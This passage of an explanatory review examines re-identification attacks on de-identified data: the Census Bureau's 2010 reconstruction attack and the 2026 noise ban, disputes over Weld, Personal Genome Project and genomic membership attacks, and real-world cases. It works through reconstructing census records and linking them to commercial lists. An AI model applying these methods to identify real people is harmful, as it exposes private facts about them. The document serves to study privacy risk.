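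| Restricted access | Washington, 2013 | Suspended sales, then set three levels of access | Weeks for the suspension, 13 months for the law |
| Restricted access | Vermont, 2018 | Released public files only on request, with fewer details | Three years or more; link to the attack unproven |
| Withdrawal | AOL, 2006 | Took the file down | Acted before the published attack |
| Withdrawal | Netflix, 2006 | Cancelled its second contest | Three years and five months |
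| Denial | Several states after Washington | Treated Washington's weakness as a special case | None |
| No change | 28 of the 30 states with weaker data | Kept their release rules, by the 2018 count | None |
| Unclear | South Korean prescriptions, 2015 | No known response to the attack | Not known |

Most data holders acted after their own data was attacked, but most who only heard about an attack did not. How quickly they acted seems to have depended on outside pressure. Washington acted quickly under national news coverage. Netflix ignored an academic paper for three years, then acted quickly once customers sued.

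None of the data holders in the table adopted differential privacy. They deleted fields, merged categories, asked for signatures or stopped publishing. Attacks helped to produce better techniques, but these holders responded with older and simpler ones. Larger zones may be good enough for a taxi file, but Washington's open file of hospital records depends on a rule whose weaknesses researchers have known since 2006.

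The table cannot show how often publishing an attack leads the data holder to respond, because it includes only famous cases. A response helps make a case famous, since it gives reporters a second story and researchers a result to cite. If a holder ignores an attack and nobody sues, the attack may soon be forgotten. The bias would remain if we added other well-known cases, such as the Australian Medicare records that the government took down in 2016 or the genetic statistics that the US National Institutes of Health removed from open access in 2008.

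There is also no comparison group of similar holders whose data nobody attacked. New York might have replaced coordinates with zones anyway, as other cities learned to handle location data. The closest comparison is among the 30 states whose released hospital data fell short of the federal standard. Researchers attacked one state's data in 2013, and it changed its rules within 13 months. Of the other 29, only California had changed its rules by the 2018 count, and it had begun its review before the attack. This suggests that an attack changes the behavior of the holder it embarrasses. But the evidence comes from a single attacked state, which was not chosen at random and had an unusually obvious fault to correct because it gave patients' ages in months.

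## Did the attack on the US census lead to better protection?

Unlike any of those data holders, the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because of an attack, which it carried out itself. After the 2010 census, it tested whether outsiders could work out individual people's answers from its published tables. It concluded that they could, and added random noise to most of the detailed figures from the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's statistics.

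The Bureau had a stronger reason to act than most data holders, because federal law forbids it to publish information that would let anyone identify a respondent. In 2010 it protected people mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It then used the swapped file to produce more than 150 billion counts, most of them for census blocks, some of which have only one resident.

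According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, the Bureau still treated the swapped records as confidential. It released individual records only as a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It did not apply these limits to the tables because statisticians had long assumed that totals reveal less than individual records, an assumption the attack tested.

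### Turning tables back into records

Suppose a block has four residents and the Bureau publishes the counts below. The numbers are made up, but the Bureau published all these kinds of counts in 2010.

| Published count | Women aged 30–34 | Men aged 30–34 | Women aged 70–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White and not Hispanic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
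| Hispanic, of any race | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so an Asian or White person can also be Hispanic. The man and the older woman are clearly White and not Hispanic. Of the two younger women, one is White, one is Asian, and one of them is Hispanic. To find out which, let w be the number of White Hispanic women aged 30–34 and a the number of Asian Hispanic women of that age. There is one White woman in the age band, and one woman who is White and not Hispanic, so

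w + 1 = 1, which gives w = 0.

There is one Hispanic woman in the age band, so

w + a = 1, which gives a = 1.

The Asian woman is therefore Hispanic, although no row in the table counts Asian Hispanic women. The attacker now has a full record for each of the four residents.

An attacker can sometimes find exact ages too, because the Bureau published ages in single years for each census tract, a larger area made up of many blocks. If the only Asian woman in her early thirties in the tract is 33, then the woman on this block must be 33.

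To put names to the records, the attacker buys a commercial list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and uses the addresses to find who lives on the block. Suppose the list includes two women in their early thirties there, Nora, 31, and Ruth, 33. Ruth must be the Asian Hispanic woman in the records. The list did not include her race or origin, so the attacker learned both from the census.

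Real blocks can have hundreds of residents, so the Bureau used a computer to search for records that fitted all the chosen tables at once. It chose only 34 of the 180 sets. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the Bureau's work, agrees that simple arithmetic on a few tables is enough to reconstruct most blocks.

Sometimes more than one set of records fits the published tables. If the table above had no row for Hispanic residents, we could not tell whether Ruth is Hispanic. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that the Bureau's reconstruction was one of a practically infinite number, each of which would attach different identities to the records.

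But an attacker can check whether any other solution exists. The Bureau later reported that in 70% of blocks, an attacker could verify that every reconstructed record was identical to one in the swapped file, with ages grouped into bands. These blocks are mostly small, since they hold only 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Muralidhar's objection still applies to larger blocks.

Even an exact copy of the swapped file can lead an attacker to a wrong conclusion about a real person, because the Bureau might have moved the matching record from another block. *Escalation of Commitment* argues that swapping therefore still protected vulnerable people. Only the Bureau could measure how well it protected them, by comparing the attacker's conclusions with people's original answers.

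### How many people did the attack identify?

In 2019 John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, reported that the attack had a 17% success rate, but accounts differ on what that figure measures. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) describes it as the share of reconstructed records that exactly matched original ones. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026), citing a court declaration by Abowd, instead reports that an attacker could identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial data. That is 17% of the 308.7 million people in the census, so the figure is almost certainly the share of people whom the attack matched correctly.

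The Bureau reported precision and recall only in 2021, when Alabama sued to stop the redesign. Using commercial lists, the attack had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.18. If 52 million matches were right, the attack made about 137 million matches in total, and about 85 million were wrong. The Bureau also ran the attack with its own names, addresses, ages and sexes, to see what an attacker with perfect outside data could do. Precision rose to 0.75 and recall to 0.64, or about 179 million people correctly matched.

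Paul Francis, a co-founder of Aircloak, replied in 2022 that a much simpler method did better. He assigned every resident the majority race and ethnicity of their block, without using age, sex or any reconstruction. If the attacker knows everyone's address, this guess has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.98. It is always right on blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity.

| Method | Outside data | Precision | Recall |
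|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's attack, as reported in 2021 | Commercial lists | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Bureau's attack, as reported in 2021 | Perfect | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Guessing the block's majority (Francis, 2022) | Perfect addresses | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Guessing, only on blocks with one race and ethnicity | Perfect addresses | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Bureau's 2023 attack, most exposed group | Commercial lists | 0.95 | 0.003 |
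| Bureau's 2023 attack, most exposed group | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because both assume perfect addresses. Francis's guess would also do worse with an outdated commercial list, which would put some people on the wrong block. Even so, the 2021 figures did not show that the attack revealed anything beyond each block's racial makeup.

An accurate guess from group statistics does not breach anyone's privacy, because it works just as well for people who are not in the data, such as someone who moved in after the census. If 18 of the 20 people on a block are White, guessing that every resident is White will be right nine times out of ten. But an attacker who learns that a particular neighbor is one of the two people who are not White has breached that neighbor's privacy. The group statistics point to the wrong answer for that neighbor, and the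 attacker gets the right one from the neighbor's own record.

Francis and Wagner make a similar point with an election. If one candidate got 600 votes and the other got 500, anyone can reconstruct all 1,100 ballots perfectly by writing down 600 votes for the first and 500 for the second, without learning how any particular person voted.

Francis suspected that majority guesses might explain all of the attack's success, but he couldn't check without the Bureau's confidential data. In its 2023 paper, the Bureau accepted that such guesses should not count and tested the attack on people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, for whom guessing the majority is always wrong. The attack's precision was at least 60% for these people. It reached 95% for the most exposed group, who were also the only people of their sex and age band on a block that the attacker could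 reconstruct exactly. Ruth would fall just outside this group because Nora shares her age band.

So the attack revealed private answers despite swapping, but the most exposed group was far smaller than the earlier figures suggested. Using commercial lists, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of about 908,000 people in this group, or 0.3% of the population. With perfect data, it did so for about 3.4 million, or 1%. Francis and Wagner call this a meaningful vulnerability but arguably not a meaningful risk.

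The Bureau replies that a determined attacker could do better, because its researchers ignored the household tables and did not use statistical methods to choose between possible reconstructions or to undo the swapping. This warning is reasonable, but nobody has shown how many more people a stronger attack would expose.

Francis had developed Diffix, a rival to differential privacy, and Abowd had led the Bureau's move to differential privacy. Because neither was neutral, it is more convincing that both now accept the 2023 measurement as evidence of a real leak.

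### What changed in 2020

Random noise stops an attacker from solving the equations reliably. If the Bureau had reported three White women and no Hispanic women aged 30–34 for the example block, the attacker would reconstruct people who do not exist and could not tell which records were real. Francis's majority guess works about as well on the 2020 data as on the 2010 data. This is how differential privacy should behave, because the noise hides individuals but preserves most of the pattern in a neighborhood.

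The added noise mainly reduces the accuracy of figures for small places and small groups. An error of two people would be serious for a block of four but trivial for a city of 100,000. The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that decide how many seats each state has in Congress.

Early tests of the new system alarmed many data users, who feared the redistricting figures would be unusable. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Alabama's lawsuit was eventually dropped, and states across the country drew their districts with the noisy data. This shows that mapmakers could use the figures, but not that the figures were accurate for every small town or minority group.

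A later lawsuit also failed to undo the change. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group filed again, and that case is ongoing, but it concerns a different method, which the Bureau used to count people in group quarters such as dormitories.

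Ruggles, a critic of the redesign, had disputed the strength of the Bureau's attack. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that he argued in 2025 that replacing the Bureau's main annual survey with fully synthetic data would do more damage to data quality than differential privacy.

The Bureau's main defense is that the alternatives were worse. Its officials say that faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data had made the old protection inadequate. The 2023 paper compared the new system with heavier swapping and with suppression (withholding some figures). It concluded that each alternative either left people exposed or damaged the data too much for drawing districts that comply with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

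Suppression removes so much because people can use published figures to learn about withheld ones. In the example block, if the Bureau withheld only the number of Asian women aged 30–34, anyone could subtract the one White woman from the two residents and see that the other was not White. The Bureau would have to withhold the White count too, and then other figures that could reveal it.

The Bureau's case is plausible, but designers of the 2020 system helped make these comparisons. The comparison also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Someone who would tolerate the exposure of a few hundred thousand people's race and ethnicity might prefer lighter protection and more accurate figures.

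### The 2026 ban on noise

In 2025 the Bureau was still planning to improve the 2020 method, or find alternatives, for the next census. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department overrode those plans with an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, that bans adding noise to any statistics the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The two agencies must instead rely on coarsening, such as wider age ranges or rounded numbers, and may use suppression only as a last resort.

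The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau therefore cannot use its 2010 or 2020 protection methods for the 2030 census. The ban does not affect existing publications.

The department's order did not include a reason for the change, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). Bureau officials have since said that noise reduces trust in statistics because it is hard to explain. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence, but did not respond when asked for examples.

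One advantage of visible protection is that readers can see that a table has wide age ranges or a missing number, but they can't see how far a noisy count is from the truth. However, a coarser table may not answer their question. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the last redistricting file without noise was for the 1980 census. It had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd expects that most mapmakers would find the coarsened 2030 data unusable.

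Johnson and Bowen object in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau toward 1980 standards that its own simulated attacks had shown to be insufficient. That criticism is strongest if the Bureau keeps publishing as much detail. Rounding the counts for Ruth's block to the nearest five would hide her, and so would combining the block with enough of its neighbors. Coarsening the data in these ways can protect people well if the Bureau is willing to publish much less.

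The Census Bureau has said only that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of what it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. At a statistics conference in August, its acting director said that its reading of the law had not changed and that it still could not publish data from which someone could reconstruct and identify individuals. Hart, who attended, reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that no products would be discontinued. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relied on notes by people at the same session, reported that the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets. Both reported that small communities are likely to lose information. Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician and co-author of the attack paper, told the session that consequences were unavoidable.

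In August the Census Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, while it assessed the order. It later scheduled the one-year results for October 29 (Census Bureau, 2026). As of December 4, it was working toward publishing the five-year results, which cover smaller places, in January 2027. It does not expect the five-year results to be completely free of added noise until the 2029 edition.

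The order may also affect what the census asks. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents cite the order to justify removing race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short form for 2030. Race and ethnicity were the private facts that the Bureau's attack revealed. Dropping the questions would stop that attack, but it would also remove information people use to check whether voting districts treat minorities fairly.

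### Did exposure bring improvement?

The attack caused the 2020 redesign, which improved privacy. The Bureau had believed its tables were safe, but when it tested them, it found a leak and adopted a method that stopped it. Its researchers describe their attack as the first by a national statistical agency to show that the reconstruction Dinur and Nissim predicted in 2003 is feasible at scale. Published theory therefore helped, as Sweeney would expect.

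Publicity about the attack did much less than the Census Bureau's internal testing to bring about the switch to differential privacy. The Bureau chose the method after that testing, and disclosed the attack's precision and recall only after it was sued over the choice. It could find and fix its own weakness because it had a strict legal duty to protect confidentiality, skilled staff and access to the true answers. Few of the hospital agencies or companies that Sweeney wanted to influence have all three.

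Publishing the attack did improve it. Alabama's lawsuit led to the disclosure of its precision. Francis's simple guess showed that a comparison was missing, and the Bureau then made it. But in August 2026, despite the criticism, the Georgetown Center for Children and Families still gave the older figure of 52 million as the finding that came before the Bureau's move to differential privacy.

Francis and Wagner say that nobody knows whether a more accurate attack would have led to a different reform. Some reform would probably have happened anyway, because the Bureau's case did not depend only on how many people it could name. Its own rules treated the swapped records as too sensitive to publish block by block, and the attack showed that it had in effect published millions of them. The law also makes no exception for a leak that affects only 1% of people.

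But a smaller figure could have led to a different kind of reform. The Bureau might have concentrated on protecting people who stand out on their blocks, perhaps by publishing fewer tables for small blocks and keeping the other tables more accurate. Its later tests are evidence against heavier swapping and suppression, but they do not show that every limited fix would have failed. With a correct measurement in 2019, the public could at least have weighed the loss of accuracy against the right number of exposed people.

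Francis argued that the Bureau had overstated how much its old protection leaked, but the ban does not correct that mistake, because it covers the old protection too. The department put accuracy first and did not answer the attack by showing that the 2020 method was unnecessary. It imposed the ban through an internal order that required no public consultation, and a later administration could revoke it just as easily.

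The Bureau plans to release a trial version of its 2030 data in mid-2027, with a simulated file of the underlying records for comparison. Researchers will be able to attack the proposed protection and check every match without exposing a real person. The Bureau has said public feedback will inform its decisions in 2028.

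## Do published attacks overstate the danger?

When the Census Bureau first measured its attack, it counted educated guesses about a neighborhood's racial makeup as privacy breaches. If published attacks often exaggerate the danger like this, they could lead to the wrong reforms, because data holders may withhold or blur useful records to stop attacks that would rarely succeed. Barth-Jones thinks this could happen with medical data, and his main example of an overstated attack is the Weld match.

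### How certain was the Weld match?

An attacker who matches a record to one name on a list can be sure of the match only if nobody missing from the list also fits, and such lists seldom include everyone. Barth-Jones calls the belief that they do "the myth of the perfect population register." The Cambridge voter list left out almost half the city's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code.

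The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. If birthdays fall at random, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is (364/365)^173, or 62%. Barth-Jones also tried 150 men, which gave 66%. He concluded that the voter list alone left about a one in three chance of error, and that news coverage had confirmed the record was Weld's. Reporters had published his hospital admission date, tests and flu diagnosis, which anyone with the insurance file could check against the record.

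This calculation overstates the doubt. Sweeney knew from the list that no other registered man in the ZIP code had Weld's birth date, so only unregistered men could have caused an error. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of the city's adults were not on the list. If that was also true of 50-year-old men, about 61 in the ZIP code were unregistered, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birth date rises to 85%.

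Arvind Narayanan, who had attacked the Netflix data, and Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's 2014 post that Sweeney did not need a complete list at all. She was looking for one man's record, and she could have found his birth date, sex and ZIP code elsewhere. If Weld was in the insurance file and only one record there had his details, that record was his, no matter how many other men in Cambridge shared them. The match could be wrong only if Weld was missing from the file and another insured man with the same details was in it. That was unlikely, because the file covered state employees and Weld was the governor.

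Sweeney's own reply was less convincing. Oram (2012) reports in *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* that she said she had not needed to know anything about Weld's hospital stay, because the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for most Americans. But the figure is about 62%, so the error that worried Barth-Jones is still quite possible. El Emam complained to Oram that nobody had fully documented the Weld attack, so several versions of the story were circulating.

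Incomplete lists matter more to an attacker who wants to name as many people as possible. In 2013 Sweeney's laboratory tried this on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers put their genetic and health data online. It searched voter lists and a public records service for 579 volunteers who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and found a single name for 241 of them (42%). But Barth-Jones, in *Press and Reporting Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks*, pointed out that the laboratory could name about 80 of these people only because their names appeared in the titles of their data files. After he removed them and the wrong matches, 23% to 27% of the 579 were left.

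That is close to his earlier estimate that the voter list could expose 29% of Cambridge residents, and about a third of Sweeney's 87%. He considers even a 23% risk unacceptable, but he thinks the same attack would probably have identified nobody if the project had followed HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard.

Journalists made the result sound worse. *Forbes* reported that the researchers had named more than 40% of a sample of anonymous participants, and the *Guardian* wrote that a professor had identified almost half without using names. The laboratory added to the confusion with a website that told visitors they were easily identifiable unless at least 730 people shared their sex, ZIP code and year of birth. This was a looser version of the faulty counting rule behind the 87% estimate. In a group of 729, only 13.6% of people have a birthday that no one else in the group shares. By Barth-Jones's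 count, 98% of Americans would have received the warning, although only 62% are unique. In a paper that year, Sweeney gave the 87% only as an upper limit.

### The 2011 review

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, screened about 1,500 articles to find out how well attacks work in general. They found 14 attacks in which someone had actually identified people, six of them on health data. They left out attacks on genetic data. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, and 34% in the attacks on health data. These averages are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 74% for health data.

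The averages also combine very different kinds of attack. Sweeney's attack on the Illinois cancer records counts as 18 re-identifications out of 20, while her match of Weld counts as 1 out of 135,000, even though she was looking only for him.

In 12 of the 14 attacks, the data holder had not met any recognized standard for de-identification, and many holders had done little more than delete names. The other two attacks were on British census records and US hospital records. The US health department commissioned the hospital attack to test the Safe Harbor standard. The team de-identified about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients under the standard and tried to match them with commercial data on named people. The hospital system checked the matches and found that two were right, a success rate of 0.013%.

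El Emam and his co-authors concluded that the evidence was too thin to show whether de-identification works. They may not have been neutral, since all four consulted on de-identification. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed that El Emam had also founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the field.

The evidence on ordinary medical records is still thin. A more recent article, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, relies on the review and its single test of health data that met a standard. Aguelal and Palmieri, in *De-Anonymization of Health Data*, found 17 papers since 2010 with practical attacks on health data, but many of the attacks were on DNA, heartbeat recordings or brain scans. Only five of the papers linked to their code, and one of the links was broken.

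Sweeney objected that the Safe Harbor test merely repeated her Weld attack on data that lacked the details the attack had used. An attacker with a different method might have done better. She misread the review when she complained that it dismissed 11 of the attacks as mere demonstrations. The review attributes 11 attacks to researchers, but it also counts 11 as verified, and it discounts attacks mainly because the data was poorly protected.

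The newspaper attack on Maine and Vermont supports her main objection, because it still produced matches after the researchers had redacted the files to the Safe Harbor standard. Its match rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.013%, but they are shares of a different total:

| Attack | Matches among people the attacker looked for | Matches among all people or hospital stays in the file |
|---|---|---|
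| Weld | 1 of 1 | 1 in 135,000 |
| Washington | 35 of 81 (43%) | About 1 in 18,500 |
| Maine, redacted to Safe Harbor | 8 of 244 (3.3%) | About 1 in 13,200 |
| Vermont, redacted to Safe Harbor | 5 of 47 (10.6%) | About 1 in 53,800 |
| Health department's Safe Harbor test | 2 of 15,000 (0.013%) | 1 in 7,500 |

By the last column, the health department's test did better than any of the newspaper attacks.

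Barth-Jones prefers to count this way. He puts the Washington risk at 1 in 16,200, including the five people the temporary worker found, and points out that an American's lifetime risk of being struck by lightning is more than twice that. But the last column depends mainly on how many names the attacker started with. Sweeney started with 81 people from a few newspapers and did not try to identify the other 648,000 patients. An employer with a record of every worker's sick leave would have a much longer list.

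Narayanan and Felten made the same point about the Netflix attack, after two defenders of de-identification wrote that it had identified only two of 480,189 customers. They replied that if someone posted a video showing how to defeat a car's security system, it would be a mistake to relax just because only one car in a million had been broken into so far.

They also argued that a low success rate can still matter. An attack that works on only 1% of Americans exposes more than three million people. A data broker can use whatever matches it gets and ignore the rest. A political rival targeting one person can check several possible matches until one proves right, so a low average success rate across the file does little to protect that person.

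Narayanan and Felten call it meaningless to estimate the probability of re-identification, because it depends on what the attacker knows. In one of their examples, El Emam's team de-identified insurance claims for a contest to predict hospital stays, and estimated a 0.84% probability of identifying a person. The team assumed that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. When the organizers asked Narayanan to attack the data, he assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and found that up to 12.5% of patients could be at risk.

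The gap shows that a single percentage is a poor guide to the danger, but the data holder can still learn from the gap that the timing of visits is a risk, which blurring would reduce. Narayanan himself thought El Emam's team had done as well as anyone could with data meant for public release, and he knew of no public database that would make a large attack possible.

### How often would a claimed match be right?

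Some attacks seem to reveal more than they do because their reported accuracy includes what the attacker already knew. In 2017 a team reported that it could reconstruct people's movements with 73% to 91% accuracy from published counts of the phones in each area. Francis and Wagner noticed that the team treated each person's home and workplace as already known. Someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in one of those two places 75% of the time, so an attacker who knew both could be about 75% accurate without learning anything new.

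Francis and Wagner make a broader criticism of membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a person is in a dataset. Researchers usually test these attacks on a group in which half the people are in the dataset, but a real attacker would usually face a group in which far fewer are.

Suppose an attack flags every member of the dataset but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The attacker tests 2,000 people. If 1,000 of them are in the data, the attack flags all 1,000 and wrongly flags 50 others, so its precision (the share of flagged people who are in the data) is 1,000 out of 1,050, or 95%. If only 20 are in the data, it flags those 20 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980. Precision falls to 20 out of 119, or 17%, although the attack's error rates are the same.

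This problem affected the 2008 attack on genome studies, which led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to change how it shared genetic data. These studies examine hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people commonly differ, and report how common each variant was among participants.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, developed the method to help forensic scientists tell whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. They could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The same method works on a study's averages. The attacker needs the target's own DNA profile and the frequency of each variant in a similar outside population. At each place in the genome, the attacker calculates

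D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|.

Y is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the target has zero, one or two copies of the variant. P is the variant's frequency in the outside population, and M is its frequency in the study. If D is above zero, the target is closer to the study group than to the outside population.

Suppose a variant makes up 30% of the copies in the outside population and 30.1% in the study, and the target has two copies of it. D is then 0.7 − 0.699, or 0.001. A single difference that small means nothing. But someone who took part in the study pulled its averages slightly toward their own values, so their average D over 500,000 places will tend to be above zero.

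NIH responded to the attack by moving summary results like these to controlled access. In *Needles in the Haystack* (2009), Braun, Rowe and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, tested the method on people who had not contributed to either group, which Homer and his colleagues had not done. They used the DNA of 2,287 women from a breast cancer study and held back 200 as outsiders. At a setting that should have wrongly flagged 5% of outsiders, the method flagged 138 of the 200, or 69%.

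The method goes wrong partly because people tend to inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together, so 500,000 places do not give 500,000 independent pieces of evidence. Small differences in ancestry between the target and the comparison groups also distort the result. When Braun and colleagues tested 90 Yoruba people from West Africa, the method wrongly flagged all of them. Using only 50,000 places cut the false alarm rate among the 200 women to 21%.

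The table applies Francis and Wagner's arithmetic to these results. The last row shows a newer attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on a machine learning model trained on Texas hospital records.

| Attack | Members flagged | Outsiders wrongly flagged | Precision if half are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and Wagner's example | 100% | 5% | 95% | 17% |
| Homer's method, 50,000 places | 96% | 21% | 82% | 4% |
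| Homer's method, stricter setting | 36% | 0.5% | 99% | 42% |
| Carlini's attack, very strict setting | 20% | 0.01% | Over 99% | 95% |

The third row is rough because the 0.5% comes from one false alarm among 200 women. But an attacker who used Homer's method to search a large population for participants would mostly pick out people who hadn't taken part. The result would be more reliable if the attacker already had reason to suspect the target, for example because she had the disease and went to the clinic that ran the study. Braun and colleagues also found that members and outsiders got clearly different scores. An attacker who knew the right cutoff score could do much better, but would usually lack the data to find it.

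The last row shows that some attacks work despite a low base rate, because an attacker can make fewer claims and be right about most of them. Francis and Wagner still consider Carlini's attack a very low risk, because they say it reaches 95% precision for only one target in 8,000. But their own formula, applied to the results they list for the attack, gives 95% precision while identifying one member in five, even if only 1% of the people tested are members. Either the list or the conclusion must be wrong. The base rate is also a weak reason to dismiss Yao and colleagues' attacks on synthetic data, which identified more than 10% of members with no false alarms.

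NIH kept its restriction on genetic summary results for ten years. A 2016 workshop held by its genome institute concluded that the risks were small and did not justify the restriction. NIH announced on November 1, 2018, that it would let anyone see the summary results of most studies again, according to the University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018).

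Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, a post on NIH's blog, that scientists had kept publishing such results in journals and public databases. Yet NIH knew of no case in which an attacker had matched someone to a study this way, except in research designed to show that it could happen. NIH kept controlled access available for more sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatized conditions. Under NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource*, the institution that submits the data decides which studies need it.

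The final rule is arguably better than the one NIH had before the attack, because it protects the studies in which taking part reveals the most. In that sense the cycle worked. But within about a year of the attack's publication, Braun and colleagues had shown how often the method identified the wrong people, and researchers did not regain open access to the official data for another nine years.

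Francis and Wagner still want researchers to keep publishing attacks, including those that pose little risk now, because these may inspire dangerous ones. They ask only that researchers report precision and recall for realistic groups.

### Does anyone attack for real?

Francis and Wagner also looked for malicious re-identification. They searched online and asked dozens of colleagues, members of several European data protection authorities, the privacy staff of two national census bureaus, a manager of a large US hospital database and the curator of a website that tracks data breaches. They found no mention of it in the surveillance documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and nothing in a brief look at criminal marketplaces. They found no malicious use even of the New York taxi file.

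They contrast this with the known drawbacks of caution. For example, Facebook protected a set of election data so heavily before sharing it that one group of researchers called the data "nearly useless."

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker who has bought a file legally can search it without leaving a trace online. Francis and Wagner accept this but argue that attackers who want to profit must usually reveal what they have learned, for example by publishing or selling it, so some evidence should have surfaced if attacks were common. Their argument is good for blackmailers and gossip columnists but less convincing for an employer, who can reject an applicant without giving the real reason.

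Sweeney found no reported privacy violations from any state hospital database either, but noted that it was unclear to whom anyone would report one. She cited a 1996 survey in which a third of the 84 large companies that replied said they used employees' medical records in decisions about hiring, firing or promotion. This suggests that some employers had a motive to look for employees in such databases, but they could have obtained the records in other ways.

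There are a few reports of real cases. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who compared a cancer registry with loan applications to find out which borrowers had cancer. In a better-documented case, a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug side effects. According to *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, the broadcaster matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and used her death in a story about the drug. The broadcaster meant to warn the public rather than harm her, but the case shows that people outside research do carry out such attacks.

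Commercial phone location data provides the clearest counterexample. In July 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available app data to report that the general secretary of the US bishops' conference had used Grindr, a gay dating app. The data listed a number for each phone instead of the owner's name, but one phone kept appearing at the official's home and office, which was enough to identify him. He resigned just before the story came out. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on similar data to identify other priests, and had shared its findings with bishops.

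*The Pillar* defended its story as journalism in the public interest, so some people would not call the attack malicious, but a man lost his job because of it. Replacing a name with a number is among the weakest kinds of de-identification, so the case is poor evidence about hospital files that meet the HIPAA standard. But it shows that some people will pay millions of dollars and do the detective work needed to expose individuals.

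Later investigations suggest that the same could happen to many others. In 2022 the FTC sued the data broker Kochava, alleging that buyers could use its location data to follow people to places such as abortion clinics and then to their homes. In 2024 German journalists got a free sample of billions of phone locations from a broker and identified several of the phones' owners. These cases show how exposed people are, but not how often anyone uses such data against them.

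Researchers had warned about this kind of data years earlier. Narayanan and Felten cite a 2013 study in which knowing four times and places was enough to single out 95% of phone users, and two were enough for more than half. An attacker is most likely to know a person's home and workplace, the same clues that identified the church official in 2021.

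## Can publication harm the people in the data, and how should attacks be disclosed?

Researchers who attack a file to expose a weakness also put names to people's records, even if no one with worse motives ever does. In 2013 two groups did this to people who had given their DNA to science. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center then held an online symposium on the ethics of such attacks. The contributors, who included one of the attackers, several volunteers from one of the studies, and Barth-Jones, disagreed about whether the researchers had wronged anyone.

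### Naming the Personal Genome Project's volunteers

The Personal Genome Project, which the Harvard geneticist George Church started, puts volunteers' DNA and health details online for anyone to study. Volunteers can leave their names off. To join, they must get every question right on an exam and sign a consent form with a warning that strangers may be able to identify them.

Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, copied all 1,130 public profiles in September 2011 and tried to name the 579 volunteers who had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code. Abu and Winn did the first matches as class projects. The attack produced names for 42% of the 579, or 23% to 27% after Barth-Jones's corrections.

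Some profiles mentioned abortions, sexual abuse or illegal drug use. The paper did not name any volunteer whose name wasn't already public, but it gave the numbers of three profiles as examples of sensitive disclosures and described a method for finding names. The team also put a copy of its data online, so a birth date that a volunteer later deleted from the project's website might remain in the copy. But the team also built a tool to help volunteers, who had almost no way to change their birth date on the website, reduce it to a year.

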